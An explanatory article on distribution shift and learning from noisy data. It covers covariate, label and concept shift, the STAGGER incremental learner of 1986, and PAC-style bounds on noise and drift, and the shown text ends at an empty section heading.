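# Distribution shift and incremental learning from noisy data

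## What it means for data to differ from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution that produced a model's training data and the distribution of the data the model is used on. It is an old practical problem in supervised machine learning, where a program learns a rule from labelled examples and applies it to unlabelled ones. A spam filter, for example, learns from old emails marked as spam or not spam, and then classifies new email. Statistical theory gives good grounds for expecting the filter to perform about as well as it did in testing if the new email resembles the old. Those grounds are gone when the email changes, and the filter may then do slightly worse or fail badly.

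Training data also contain mistakes, and many programs have to learn from examples that keep arriving for months or years. Errors and real changes are then mixed in one stream, and the two can look the same.

### The assumption of a single distribution

In this section, x is an input (such as the words of an email) and y is its label (spam or not spam). Most machine learning assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (IID). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) defines this as the assumption that the training examples and the examples awaiting a prediction are independent draws from the same unknown distribution. This is like filling an urn with slips listing every possible email and its label, then drawing both the training set and all future email from that urn, putting each slip back after it is drawn. *From Approximation to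 Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls the assumption a contract that deployment often breaks, such as when a medical model moves to another hospital or a vision system gets a new camera.

Call the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q. Count 1 each time a model f gives the wrong label and 0 each time it gives the right one. The expected error under P, written R_P(f), is the average of that count over all pairs (x, y), each weighted by its probability under P. It equals the probability that f misclassifies a fresh draw from P. The expected error under Q, R_Q(f), is the same average with the weights taken from Q. Zhao writes the relation between the two as

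R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f),

where Δ(f) is the price of changing distributions. The price can be negative, since error falls if easy cases become more common.

Developers usually estimate a model's error by testing it on labelled examples they set aside before training. These examples come from P, like the training data, so the average error on them is a good estimate of R_P(f). At an error rate of 5%, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 held-out examples and about 0.02 with a million. But drawing more examples from P doesn't reduce the uncertainty about Δ(f), because none of them comes from Q.

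Any method with a guarantee under shift has to assume some relation between P and Q, usually that some part of the distribution stays fixed. Zhao gives a short proof. As an illustration, suppose a lender trains a model only on salaried applicants and then starts to accept applications from the self-employed. Consider two possible worlds with identical salaried applicants, where every self-employed applicant repays in one and defaults in the other. The training data, and therefore the model, are the same in both worlds, so whatever the model predicts for a self-employed applicant is wrong in one of them.

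### Which part changes

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution of inputs and labels:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

The first split describes picking an email at random from everything that arrives, then working out how likely an email with those words is to be spam. The second describes deciding whether the email is spam, then working out which words that kind of email tends to contain. In each split, either factor can change while the other stays the same.

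Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same (statisticians call an input a "covariate"). Suppose a speech recogniser trained mostly on young adults is installed in a nursing home. A given sound still stands for the same word, but the sounds occur in different proportions. A model that had learned P(y | x) perfectly would still give the best possible predictions. Real models learn it best where training examples were plentiful, and covariate shift can make inputs more common where those examples were scarce. Covariate shift can also make the task itself harder. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with a single numerical input, in which the probability of a positive label climbs steeply from near 0 to near 1 around x = 0. The inputs cluster around −2 and 2 in training but around −1 and 1 in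 use, so more of them fall close to x = 0, where the label is hardest to predict.

Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, a doctor sees more influenza in winter than in summer, but the illness produces the same symptoms in both seasons.

Concept shift is a change in how labels depend on inputs. Gama (2013) gives the example of someone following an online news stream whose interests change while the mix of incoming articles stays the same. An article that was worth recommending last month no longer is, but the incoming articles show no sign of the change. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of systems that may decline to answer, makes the same point formally: when P(x) has not changed, comparing old and new inputs gives no signal for correcting the model, so new labels are needed.

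### A screening test in two populations

Label shift can cause problems even when neither the disease nor the test has changed, as simple arithmetic shows. For example, a test might have 90% sensitivity (it is positive for 90% of people who have the disease) and 90% specificity (it is negative for 90% of people who do not). Its makers try it on a group in which half the people are ill, and a clinic then uses it on a population in which 5% are.

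| Per 1,000 people | Half are ill | 5% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive result | 450 | 45 |
| Healthy, positive result | 50 | 95 |
| All positive results | 500 | 140 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 90% | about 32% |

In the clinic, 140 of every 1,000 people test positive, but only 45 of them are ill, so about two in three positive results are false alarms. This happens because 10% of the 950 healthy people test positive, and these 95 false positives now outnumber the true ones.

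The test's overall error rate is the same in both populations, at 100 errors per 1,000 people, so Δ(f) is exactly zero. A developer who watched only the error rate would miss the large change in how reliable a particular prediction is. In the clinic, declaring everybody healthy would produce only 50 errors per 1,000, half as many as the test makes. *Shift Happens* (2021) sets out how to adjust for the change with Bayes' theorem, but the clinic has to know the new class frequencies first.

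The same thing happens in current systems. The *Available Guardrails* experiments used CLINC, a collection of requests to a software assistant, including some the assistant can't handle. Those requests made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool. When they made up 30% of the traffic, the unadjusted system's precision (the share of its accepted predictions that were right) fell to 0.753. Reweighting with the exact new frequencies restored precision to 0.935, but the system then declined more than half of all requests.

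### Telling one kind of shift from another

Suppose now that the clinic has the test results but no diagnoses. It observes only that 14% of results are positive, whereas the makers of the test found 50%. Label shift explains this if 5% of the population are ill, and a positive result is then right about 32% of the time. But covariate shift explains it equally well. Perhaps a hospital has already taken in most of the people who tested positive, selecting them by their result alone. Then a positive result among those who remain still means illness 90% of the time and a negative one 10% of the time, so about 21% of the clinic's population are ill. The clinic should reinterpret its positive results under label shift but not under covariate shift, and it cannot determine from the test results alone which has occurred.

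This is an instance of a general problem. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), which is about estimating how common each class is in a new population, notes that under its assumptions, label shift cannot be distinguished from covariate shift using data alone. Distinguishing them takes other information, typically knowledge of how the data came about. Moreno-Torres and colleagues make that knowledge part of their definitions. They argue that in some problems the inputs determine the label, as when a cardholder's behaviour determines whether a transaction is fraud, while in others the label produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. They use the term "covariate shift" only for the first kind of problem and "label shift" only for the second.

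Label shift also changes P(y | x), as the screening test shows, so a change in P(y | x) is not enough to define concept shift. Where the label produces the inputs, Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term only for a change in P(x | y), the typical appearance of each class, while the class frequencies stay the same. A single real event can involve both kinds of shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, uses a pandemic to illustrate label shift, because a patient with given symptoms becomes more likely to have the disease. It also uses COVID-19 to illustrate concept shift, because a patchy haze on a chest X-ray that meant bacterial pneumonia before 2020 might afterward call for the label COVID-19 pneumonia. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered the problem impossible to solve when both factors of a split changed at once.

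Definitions vary between papers, so they are worth checking. González and colleagues list eight names for label shift, among them "target shift", "prior probability shift" and "global drift". Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(y | x), the opposite of the usual meaning. "Drift" usually means that the change happens over time in a stream of data, and concept drift is concept shift that happens in this way.

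The passage of time is one of several reasons data can differ from the training data. Researchers who survey students at their own university get a sample that never matched the general population. Lenders do not find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid, so their repayment records cover only people approved under an earlier rule. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) adds the case of a class that was absent from the training data, where adjusting the frequencies of the old classes cannot help.

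### Errors in the labels and errors in the inputs

Noise is different from shift, though it can look like shift. Label noise means that some training examples have the wrong label. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) lists annotator mistakes and subjective judgement among the causes. A user who marks a newsletter she signed up for as spam adds label noise to a spam filter's training data. *Enabling Smart Data* (2017) also counts contradictory examples, which have identical inputs but different labels, as label noise.

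Errors in the inputs corrupt an example's description but leave its label correct. *Beyond incremental processing* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) gives the examples of a temperature sensor that sometimes reads too high and sometimes too low, and a leaking rain gauge that can only read too low. Label noise usually does more damage than input noise, according to both *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* and *Enabling Smart Data*, probably because an example has only one label but many input values, which can make up for one another.

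A prediction can fail even when nobody has made a mistake. Low pressure and high wind only sometimes bring rain, so even the best possible rule based on those two readings will fail on some days. A program that compares its prediction with the outcome cannot distinguish such a day from one on which the observer recorded the wrong weather. Schlimmer and Granger therefore used "noise" to mean any imperfect feedback.

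Errors in labels or inputs can look like distribution shift. If 5% of people have a disease and the records get 2% of all diagnoses wrong in either direction, the records will show 6.8% ill, because mistakes about the many healthy people outnumber mistakes about the few sick ones. A comparison with cleaner records would suggest that the disease had spread. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the same observed shift in a deployed model's inputs can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the data. Similarly, a rain gauge's readings may fall because the season is dry or because the gauge is blocked, and repairing the gauge helps only if it is blocked. Labels that would help to identify the source of a shift often arrive late or never.

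### A single wrong prediction

How much this matters to a learning program depends on when the program learns. A batch learner processes a fixed collection of examples together, as many times as it needs to, and produces a model that does not change afterwards. Schlimmer and Granger cite ID3, Ross Quinlan's program for building decision trees, which examined a large set of examples repeatedly and could not alter a finished tree to take in a new example. If the world changes, somebody has to notice, collect new data and train a new model. An incremental learner updates its model as each example arrives, without retraining on all the earlier ones. It can follow a changing world, but it must repeatedly determine how much weight to give a new example relative to the old ones.

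Deciding whether to keep a rule is hardest when a prediction fails. *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) illustrates the problem with a fox that hunts rabbits by coat colour, which is brown in summer but not in winter, and with a volcanic eruption after which the familiar signs of rain stop working. If a rain forecast fails because of noise, the forecaster should keep the rule, since changing it would make later forecasts worse, but if concept drift has begun, the forecaster should drop the rule, since each day's delay adds more errors.

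A single failure is usually not enough to tell whether the cause was noise or a change. Suppose that a sound rule fails on 10% of examples because of noise, that it would fail on half of them after a change, and that the chance that a change has just happened is one in a thousand. By Bayes' theorem, one failure raises that chance to about 0.5%. Five failures in a row raise it to about 76%, but by then the program has made five errors. At the same noise rate, a program that dropped its rule at the first failure would discard a sound rule about once in every ten examples. The calculation also requires the noise rate and the frequency of change, which a program in a new environment does not have. Schlimmer and Granger wrote STAGGER, a program that learns from one example at a time, for streams where neither number is given.

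## STAGGER, 1986: a program that learns from noisy and changing examples

In the early 1980s, most programs that learned concepts from examples assumed that every example was described and labeled correctly and that the concept never changed. Tom Mitchell's version-space method, for instance, kept track of all the rules that agreed with every example so far, so a single wrong label could make it permanently discard the correct rule. It learned incrementally but could only remove rules, so it had no obvious way to follow a changing concept. A later modification could tolerate a little noise or learn rules containing "or", but according to Schlimmer and Granger it could not do both.

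Quinlan's ID3 coped better with noise. It builds a decision tree, which classifies an example by testing one attribute after another, and it chooses for each test the attribute that gives the most information about the label. A tree that grows until it fits every training example also fits the wrong labels, so Quinlan added a statistical test that stopped a branch from growing when the remaining pattern could easily be chance. He tried the program with random errors in both labels and attribute values. *Beyond incremental processing*, the shorter of Schlimmer and Granger's two 1986 papers on STAGGER, reports his conclusion that it performed close to the best possible level.

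ID3, however, was a batch learner and ignored the order in which examples arrived. If the concept changed halfway through the collection, old and new examples would contradict one another, and ID3 would have to treat the contradictions as noise. Schlimmer and Granger considered having the program keep a queue of examples, retest its tree on the whole queue whenever a new example arrived, and build a new tree when the old one misclassified too many. They judged that this would take too much storage and computing time. STAGGER keeps running counts instead of examples.

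### Conditions and their weights

*Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, the longer paper, introduces STAGGER using objects that have a size (small, medium or large), a colour (red, blue or green) and a shape (circle, square or triangle). The program starts with nine conditions, one for each value, such as "colour = red". It can later combine these with "and", "or" and "not", so it can in principle express any rule about these attributes.

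Every condition has two weights, which Schlimmer and Granger took from Prospector, a 1970s program for mineral exploration. Write F for "the condition matches" and O for "the example is positive", meaning that it belongs to the concept. The weights are

LS = p(F | O) / p(F | not O)

LN = p(not F | O) / p(not F | not O).

LS, or logical sufficiency, is the number by which a match multiplies the odds that an example is positive. LN, or logical necessity, is the number by which the lack of a match multiplies them. A condition that is evidence for the concept has an LS above 1 and an LN below 1, and an irrelevant condition has both weights equal to 1. Suppose a condition matches 3 in 10 positive examples and 1 in 10 negative ones. Then LS is 3 and LN is 7/9, so a match triples the odds, while the lack of a match lowers them by only about a fifth.

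The program computes both weights from four counts:

| | Condition matches | Condition does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Positive example | C_P | I_P |
| Negative example | I_N | C_N |

The letter C marks examples that confirm the condition as a predictor, and I marks examples that count against it. Since p(F | O) is C_P / (C_P + I_P), and the other probabilities follow in the same way,

LS = C_P (I_N + C_N) / [I_N (C_P + I_P)]

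LN = I_P (I_N + C_N) / [C_N (C_P + I_P)].

Some other programs of the time gave each rule a single strength, which rose when the rule was right and fell when it was wrong. Pat Langley had shown that such a program could follow simple changes in a concept. But any failure lowered the strength, so in Schlimmer and Granger's view the program treated every failure as a sign of change. STAGGER keeps four counts, which distinguish missing a positive example from matching a negative one, and it relies on that distinction to handle noise.

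To classify an example, the program starts with the prior odds, which are the number of positive examples so far divided by the number of negative ones. It multiplies these odds by the LS of every condition that matches the example and the LN of every condition that does not. It predicts "positive" if the result is above 1 and "negative" if it is below 1, and guesses at random if it is exactly 1.

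### A wrong prediction

Schlimmer and Granger illustrate the calculation with 14 weather records that they took from Quinlan. Each gives the outlook, temperature, humidity and wind, with a positive or negative label. After a few examples, STAGGER meets a rainy, cool, windy day with normal humidity. These are the weights it uses:

| Condition | Matches? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| outlook = rain | yes | LS 1.00 |
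| temperature = cool | yes | LS 0.99 |
| humidity = normal | yes | LS 1.24 |
| windy = true | yes | LS 0.83 |
| outlook = sunny | no | LN 1.31 |
| outlook = overcast | no | LN 0.87 |
| temperature = mild | no | LN 0.92 |
| temperature = hot | no | LN 1.19 |
| humidity = high | no | LN 1.24 |
| windy = false | no | LN 0.83 |

The four LS weights multiply to 1.02 and the six LN weights to 1.28. With prior odds of 1.09, the odds that the day is positive are 1.09 × 1.02 × 1.28 = 1.42, or a probability of about 59%. The program predicts "positive", but the day is negative.

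The multiplication treats the conditions as independent evidence, although they are not independent. Humidity in these records is either normal or high, so "humidity = normal" and "humidity = high" carry the same information, and the program applies the factor of 1.24 twice. It also counts the wind twice. Counting each fact once would give odds of about 1.38, so the repetition makes little difference here, but double counting can make the program overconfident.

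STAGGER first updates its counts. The day was negative, so it raises I_N for "outlook = rain" and the three other conditions that matched, and C_N for the six that did not. This makes the program slightly less likely to repeat the mistake. Because it made an error, it also searches for a better condition.

### Building new conditions

Weights on single attribute values are enough only for linearly separable concepts. They fail, for example, on the concept "small or red but not both". If all sizes, colours and shapes are equally common, neither "small" nor "red" gives a usable rule by itself, because what each one implies depends on the other. A program that can only adjust these weights could never learn the concept, however many examples it processed.

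STAGGER builds compound conditions only after a wrong prediction. A false positive suggests that the description is too general, so the program proposes a narrower condition by joining two existing ones with "and". After a false negative, it joins two with "or" to make a broader one. After either error, it can also propose negating a condition that predicts badly.

The program uses the two weights to choose which conditions to combine into a rule. A father is a parent and male, but neither property is enough by itself, since a mother is also a parent and a childless brother is also male. Each part of an "and" rule is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and the program finds such conditions by looking for a low LN. Each part of an "or" rule is sufficient but not necessary, so there the program looks for a high LS.

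In the weather example, the error was a false positive. STAGGER takes the matching condition with the lowest LN, which is "humidity = normal" at 0.81. It then takes the non-matching condition with the lowest LN, "windy = false" at 0.83, and joins them into "humidity = normal and windy = false". This excludes the windy day that caused the error. (One sentence in the paper has "lowest LS" for the second choice, but the numbers and the paper's general rule both fit LN.) The program also tries to negate "windy = true". Since "windy = false" is already on the list, it only removes "windy = true".

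The program adds the new condition provisionally. If the condition's LN falls below 0.81, the lower of its two parents' values, it becomes established and the program removes the parents from the active list. If its weights level off before that, the program removes the new condition instead. "Or" conditions are tested the same way using LS, which must rise above the higher of the parents' values. A further restriction on which parents may be used limits the list to twice the number of attribute values, or 18 for the coloured objects.

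STAGGER eventually forms the rule "(humidity = normal and windy = false) or outlook = overcast" from the weather records. The rule alone classifies 12 of the 14 days correctly, and the full set of weighted conditions gets the other two right. So the program can fit a small table, but Schlimmer and Granger did not test it on new days.

STAGGER can still remove an established condition. The program saves the parents it removed, and if the condition's weight later falls back past the threshold, it restores them to compete with the condition they formed. This backtracking is how STAGGER abandons outdated rules. Schlimmer (1987) points out in his doctoral dissertation, *Concept acquisition through representational adjustment*, that no separate part of the program detects that the concept has changed.

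### One-sided and two-sided errors

Schlimmer and Granger distinguish systematic noise, in which errors go in only one direction, from random noise, in which they go in both. Their leaking rain gauge makes systematic errors because it can miss rain but cannot show water on a dry day. The table below gives invented figures for four gauges over 50 wet and 50 dry days. The condition is "the gauge shows water", and the positive label is rain.

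| Gauge | C_P | I_P | I_N | C_N | LS | LN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | no limit | 0 |
| Misses 10 wet days | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 | no limit | 0.20 |
| Gives 10 false alarms | 50 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Makes 5 errors of each kind | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 9 | 0.11 |

The last three gauges all make ten errors. When the leaking gauge shows water, it has certainly rained, so its LS is infinite. In practice, starting the counts above zero keeps the weights finite. When the gauge with false alarms shows no water, it has certainly been dry, so its LN is 0. The last gauge never gives a conclusive reading. One weight can therefore stay at its best possible value despite many errors in one direction, but even a few errors in both directions worsen both weights.

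Schlimmer and Granger tested the whole program on a simple "and" concept by replacing the labels of some training examples with random ones. At the highest noise level, half the examples had random labels, and about half of those were right by chance, so roughly a quarter of all the labels were wrong. When all the random labels fell on positive examples, STAGGER still learned an accurate description, because the negative examples kept their correct labels. When the random labels fell on both classes, Schlimmer and Granger called its performance "still reasonable" but "severely degraded".

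Because of this tolerance, a condition that matches every positive example gets a strong weight even if it also matches many negative ones, and the program then tends to predict "positive" too often. Schlimmer and Granger acknowledge this and compare the program with animals that respond to an unreliable signal.

In *Beyond incremental processing*, Schlimmer and Granger say outright that the method tolerates systematic noise "but not random noise". A year later, Schlimmer reported a much better result with random noise in his dissertation. He trained the program on objects with three attributes until its accuracy levelled off, then tested it on correctly labelled examples, with ten runs at each noise level. Accuracy stayed high for both an "and" and an "or" concept until every training label was random.

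The weights help explain how this is possible. Suppose that half the examples are positive and that 80% of the labels are random, so that 40% are wrong. A condition that matches the true concept exactly will match 60% of the examples labelled positive and 40% of those labelled negative, which gives an LS of 1.5. This is weak evidence in the right direction, and with enough examples it can be distinguished from chance. The 1986 papers do not give the length of the noisy training, so longer training may account for the better result. Schlimmer had also changed the backtracking procedure by then.

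His dissertation also varied the noise separately in each class. Random labels on negative examples did more damage to an "and" concept, while random labels on positive examples did more damage to an "or" concept. Even without noise, each part of an "and" rule matches many negative examples. Wrongly labelling some negatives as positive adds positive examples that the part doesn't match, so the evidence for each part has errors in both directions.

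### Rats and warning signals

The distinction between the two kinds of error came partly from experiments on animal conditioning. In such an experiment, a rat might hear a tone (the cue) before a mild shock. The psychologist Robert Rescorla reported in 1968 that rats learned to treat the cue as a warning only if a shock was more likely after the cue than without it:

p(shock | cue) > p(shock | no cue).

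Schlimmer and Granger match four kinds of training to the four kinds of evidence in the gauge table. An animal learns if the cue and shock always come together. It also learns if the cue sometimes comes without the shock, as when a gauge gives a false alarm. They predicted that it would also learn if the shock sometimes came without the cue, as when a gauge misses rain. They report that learning fails if the cue and the shock each sometimes come alone, even if this happens only a few times.

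STAGGER matches the conditioning results only loosely. Nobody had yet tested the prediction about shocks without a cue, and in 1987 Schlimmer wrote that the experiments still had not been run. The weights also do not imply that a few errors in each direction should prevent learning. The gauge that makes five errors of each kind has an LS of 9, and rain is far more likely when the gauge shows water than when it does not, so the gauge easily satisfies Rescorla's inequality. The conditioning results gave Schlimmer and Granger a reason to choose weights that favour one-sided errors, but they do not show that STAGGER learns as animals do.

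### Three concepts in a row

To test the program on concept drift, Schlimmer and Granger gave it a stream of coloured objects and changed the meaning of "positive" twice without warning:

1. size = small and colour = red
2. colour = green or shape = circle
3. size = medium or large

Accuracy fell immediately after each change, then recovered as STAGGER revised its conditions. In all three phases, the program found the exact definition and ranked it above every other condition on its list. The list grew sharply after each change because backtracking restored the parts of conditions that had stopped working. The companion paper reports a similar experiment with three slightly different concepts.

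These changes are large. The first relabels 16 of the 27 possible objects, and the second relabels 13. If all the objects are equally common, a program that kept its old rule would be wrong 59% of the time after the first change and 48% of the time after the second. Drift that relabelled only 5% of objects would be much harder to notice, and with noisy labels it could easily be mistaken for noise. The first concept covers only 3 of the 27 objects, so under the same assumption a program that always answered "negative" would be right 89% of the time before the first change.

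Schlimmer later tried smaller changes with a larger set of attributes. He trained the program on rules with five parts and replaced between one and five of them. The program made fewer errors before recovering when he replaced fewer parts, because backtracking could keep the parts that still worked.

### Slower relearning after longer training

In another experiment, Schlimmer and Granger gave STAGGER more than four times as much training on each concept before changing it. The program then took considerably longer to recover.

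Most of this follows from the counts. Suppose that a condition has matched all of n positive examples and none of n negative ones, and that the relation then reverses completely. After m positive and m negative examples of the reversed relation, the four counts are C_P = n, I_P = m, I_N = m and C_N = n, and the formula for LS reduces to n/m. The weight returns to the neutral value of 1 only when m equals n, so a relation built on 100 positive and 100 negative examples takes another 100 of each to cancel, compared with 20 of each for one built on 20. Backtracking can begin before that point, since it depends on a threshold, but it uses the same slowly changing weights.

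Large counts slow recovery, but they also protect a good rule from noise, because a few wrong labels hardly affect them. STAGGER could let old evidence fade, and in the weather example the counts do shrink slightly, to 99% of their value after an increase. Schlimmer and Granger do not say whether the drift experiments used the same decay. The slowdown resembles what later researchers called loss of plasticity in neural networks, though in STAGGER it comes from accumulated counts.

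Schlimmer measured the effect more closely in his dissertation. After the program had learned a concept, he gave it as many as 100 more examples before replacing one of the concept's two parts. The more extra examples it had processed, the more errors it made before it learned the new version.

Schlimmer and Granger present the slowdown as realistic, since animals also find it harder to revise what they have learned thoroughly. They cite a 1971 study by Shepard Siegel and Michael Domjan. But as Schlimmer describes it, the groups of animals had different kinds of earlier experience, such as the cue alone, the shock alone or the two in random order. The study supports the claim that earlier experience can slow later learning, but it is weaker evidence that more of the same experience slows it further.

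### Noise or change

STAGGER distinguishes noise from drift by the kind of error that accumulates. It drops an "and" condition that misses too many positive examples, which suggests that the condition has become too narrow. It also drops an "or" condition that matches too many negative examples. Errors of the opposite kind have much less effect, and the program treats them as noise.

*Beyond incremental processing* tests STAGGER on noisy examples of an "or" concept it had already learned. Schlimmer and Granger gave random labels to a quarter of the positive examples, which made the condition appear to match some negative examples, and accuracy did not fall. Schlimmer later gave random labels to a quarter of the examples in both classes, again after STAGGER had learned an "or" concept, and its accuracy on correctly labelled examples stayed high.

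Under this rule, the program can also treat a real change as noise. Suppose the concept narrows from "small and red" to "small, red and circular". The old condition now also matches small red squares and triangles, but it still matches every positive example, so its LN stays low and backtracking does not begin. The program can still recover, because each false positive leads it to propose a narrower condition, but it has to find the new condition without first dropping the old one.

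The order of the examples provides some of the missing information. Schlimmer and Granger return to the fox whose prey changes colour. The fox should replace "white" with "brown" if all the white rabbits come before the brown ones, but learn "white or brown" if the two colours are mixed. A batch learner that ignores order receives the same examples in both cases, so it has no basis for choosing between the two answers.

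### How demanding the tests were

Most of the evidence comes from artificial problems with few attributes and an exact rule to find. The largest task in the 1986 paper is a chess endgame in which the program learns to classify Black's knight as safe or unsafe. Describing the 95,480 board positions with 16 simple attributes leaves only 3,259 different descriptions. Schlimmer and Granger first trained STAGGER to recognise when the black king could move next to the knight, and the resulting rule was right for more than 99% of the descriptions. The program then used that concept as an extra attribute when learning whether the knight was safe. This was a useful demonstration of building on earlier learning, but it did not test noise or change, because the labels were correct and the rules of chess stayed the same.

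The dissertation also tested the program on less tidy data, including descriptions of edible and poisonous mushrooms and the voting records of members of the US Congress. Almost half of the voting records had at least one vote missing. Schlimmer reported that the program learned reasonably accurate descriptions in both tasks. Neither task tested whether it could follow a concept that changed over time.

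STAGGER also receives the true label immediately after every prediction, and its counts, proposals and backtracking all depend on that feedback. A lender that approves a loan may wait years to learn whether the borrower repays, and during that time a program of this kind would keep using its old weights. Schlimmer and Granger acknowledge that the program needs feedback, but they do not test what happens when the feedback is late.

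The drift experiments used correct labels, and the noise experiments kept the concept fixed. The results show that STAGGER could handle each problem separately in small domains. Schlimmer and Granger had set out to tell change from noise when both were present in one stream, and the experiments did not test how well STAGGER could do this. The three concepts still became a standard test, and the FLORA programs of the 1990s used them.

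## Limits on noise and drift, and learners that forget, 1988 to 1998

Schlimmer found that STAGGER could stay accurate until every training label was random. A general theorem from the same period helps explain this. If labelling errors are random and affect fewer than half the examples, a learner with enough examples can still find a good rule. But when the world is changing, early examples go out of date while the learner collects more.

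### How much data noise costs

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) used the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework, which Leslie Valiant had proposed in 1984. The learner draws random examples and must find, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error is below ε. Angluin and Laird illustrate this with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by sight, after a training period in which officers search every traveller. The official might accept an error of 20% (ε = 0.2) and want to be 98% sure of achieving it (δ = 0.02).

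Suppose that the official has N = 1,000 candidate rules and that one of them is right. If every label is correct, the official can discard a rule at its first mistake. A rule with an error above ε agrees with m random examples with a probability of less than (1 − ε)^m, so

m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ)

examples are enough to eliminate all the bad rules with the required confidence. In this case m is 55.

If some labels are wrong, the right rule also disagrees with some examples, and this method would discard it. Angluin and Laird instead choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Let each label be wrong with probability η, independently of everything else, and let e be a rule's true error. The rule disagrees with a label when exactly one of the two is wrong, so its rate of disagreement is

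e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + e(1 − 2η).

If a fraction η of the labels are flipped at random, the correct rule disagrees with the labels at rate η, and a rule with true error ε disagrees at rate η + ε(1 − 2η). Noise therefore shrinks the gap between the two rules from ε to ε(1 − 2η). The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so noise multiplies the number needed by 1/(1 − 2η)². This factor is about 1.6 at 10% noise and 25 at 40%. At 50% noise the gap disappears and the labels carry no information.

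For the customs official, Angluin and Laird's bound gives these numbers:

| Wrong labels | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|
| None | about 580 |
| 10% | about 900 |
| 40% | about 14,400 |

The first number is larger than 55 because the method compares rates of disagreement and does not use the fact that, without noise, a single mistake is enough to reject a rule. Laird had already derived a tighter bound in his 1987 doctoral dissertation.

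The official does not need to know the noise rate in advance. The right rule has the lowest expected rate of disagreement with the examples, and that rate equals η, so the lowest rate observed among the candidates estimates η. Angluin and Laird's procedure guesses that η is below 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, drawing a larger sample each time, until the lowest observed rate is clearly below the guess. This works only if one candidate is right for the whole sample. If the smugglers change their habits halfway through, every rule may disagree with many of the examples, and the procedure will treat the change as noise.

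### Noise outside the theorem

The theorem assumes that every example has the same chance of a wrong label. Angluin and Laird show how learning can fail without this assumption, using an example with two objects, a and b, both positive. Object a makes up 10% of the examples and is mislabeled 60% of the time, while object b makes up the other 90% and is mislabeled 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of all labels, but a rule that calls only b positive disagrees with 47.2%. More data would only make the learner more likely to choose the wrong rule. In practice, the assumption often fails because people mislabel difficult cases more than easy ones.

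Deliberate errors are worse still, as when smugglers in Angluin and Laird's example sometimes plant contraband on innocent travellers to confuse the official during training. If an adversary can replace a share η of the examples with anything, the method works only when η is below ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the error allowed in the learned rule. For an allowed error of 20% the limit is about 17% of examples, and for 1% it is about 1%. Angluin and Laird cite a proof by Michael Kearns and Ming Li that this limit is tight. Errors in the inputs also fall outside the theorem, because they change the distribution of the examples as well as the labels.

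Even with random noise, finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take too much computing. Angluin and Laird prove that the problem is NP-complete for rules that join attributes with "and", so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. For a large class of rules, they avoid this difficulty by testing each part separately. Take the concept "small and red". Every object that is not small is truly negative, so only a share η of them have positive labels. But some objects that are not circles are small and red, so a larger share of non-circles have positive labels. At 10% noise, with all sizes and colours equally common, the shares are 10% and about 19%. The learner can therefore keep "small" and reject "circle" without comparing whole rules. STAGGER's separate counts for each condition use similar evidence, but without a guarantee.

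### How long to keep an example

A learner can track a changing concept by keeping only its m most recent examples, called its window, and choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. If the window is too short, the choice depends too much on which examples happened to be drawn, but if it is too long, it includes outdated examples.

The error due to chance is roughly √(d/m), where d measures the complexity of the rules the learner can choose from. The usual measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. Rules of the form "positive if the temperature is above t" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give one temperature either label but can't label the lower of two temperatures positive and the higher one negative.

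The error due to stale examples is at most about mΔ if the distribution changes by no more than Δ at each step. Ignoring constants, the total is

error ≈ √(d/m) + mΔ.

The two terms are equal when m = (d/Δ²)^(1/3), and each is then (dΔ)^(1/3). With d = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, the window is about 1,000 examples and the error is about 0.1, ignoring constants. A window of 100 would raise the first term to about 0.3, and a window of 10,000 would raise the second to 1, where the bound no longer restricts the error. Because of the cube root, drift must be eight times slower to halve the error.

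In *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, Mohri and Muñoz Medina derive this trade-off for a learner that may have no perfect rule to choose from. To keep its error within ε of the best available rule's, the learner needs drift no faster than about ε³/d per step. They credit this rate to Philip Long, who published it in *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* (1999). Barve and Long had already shown in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (1996) that the rate cannot be improved in general.

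Random label noise at rate η makes the trade-off worse. It narrows the gap between good and bad rules, which effectively divides the first term by 1 − 2η. Rebalancing the terms multiplies both the best window and the error by (1 − 2η)^(−2/3), which is about 3 at 40% noise. Without drift, the learner could make up for that much noise by collecting 25 times as many examples, but with drift the best it can do is lengthen the window about threefold and accept about three times the error.

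These are worst-case limits, and they depend on how one measures change. Earlier analyses used the total difference between two distributions. Mohri and Muñoz Medina count only differences that affect how well the available rules perform. In their example, one distribution's points lie in a tall rectangle reaching far up, and the other's lie in a tall rectangle reaching far down. The rectangles hardly overlap, so the total difference is almost as large as it can be. But if every available rule uses only a point's horizontal position, the change does not affect any rule's performance.

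### The fastest drift a learner can follow

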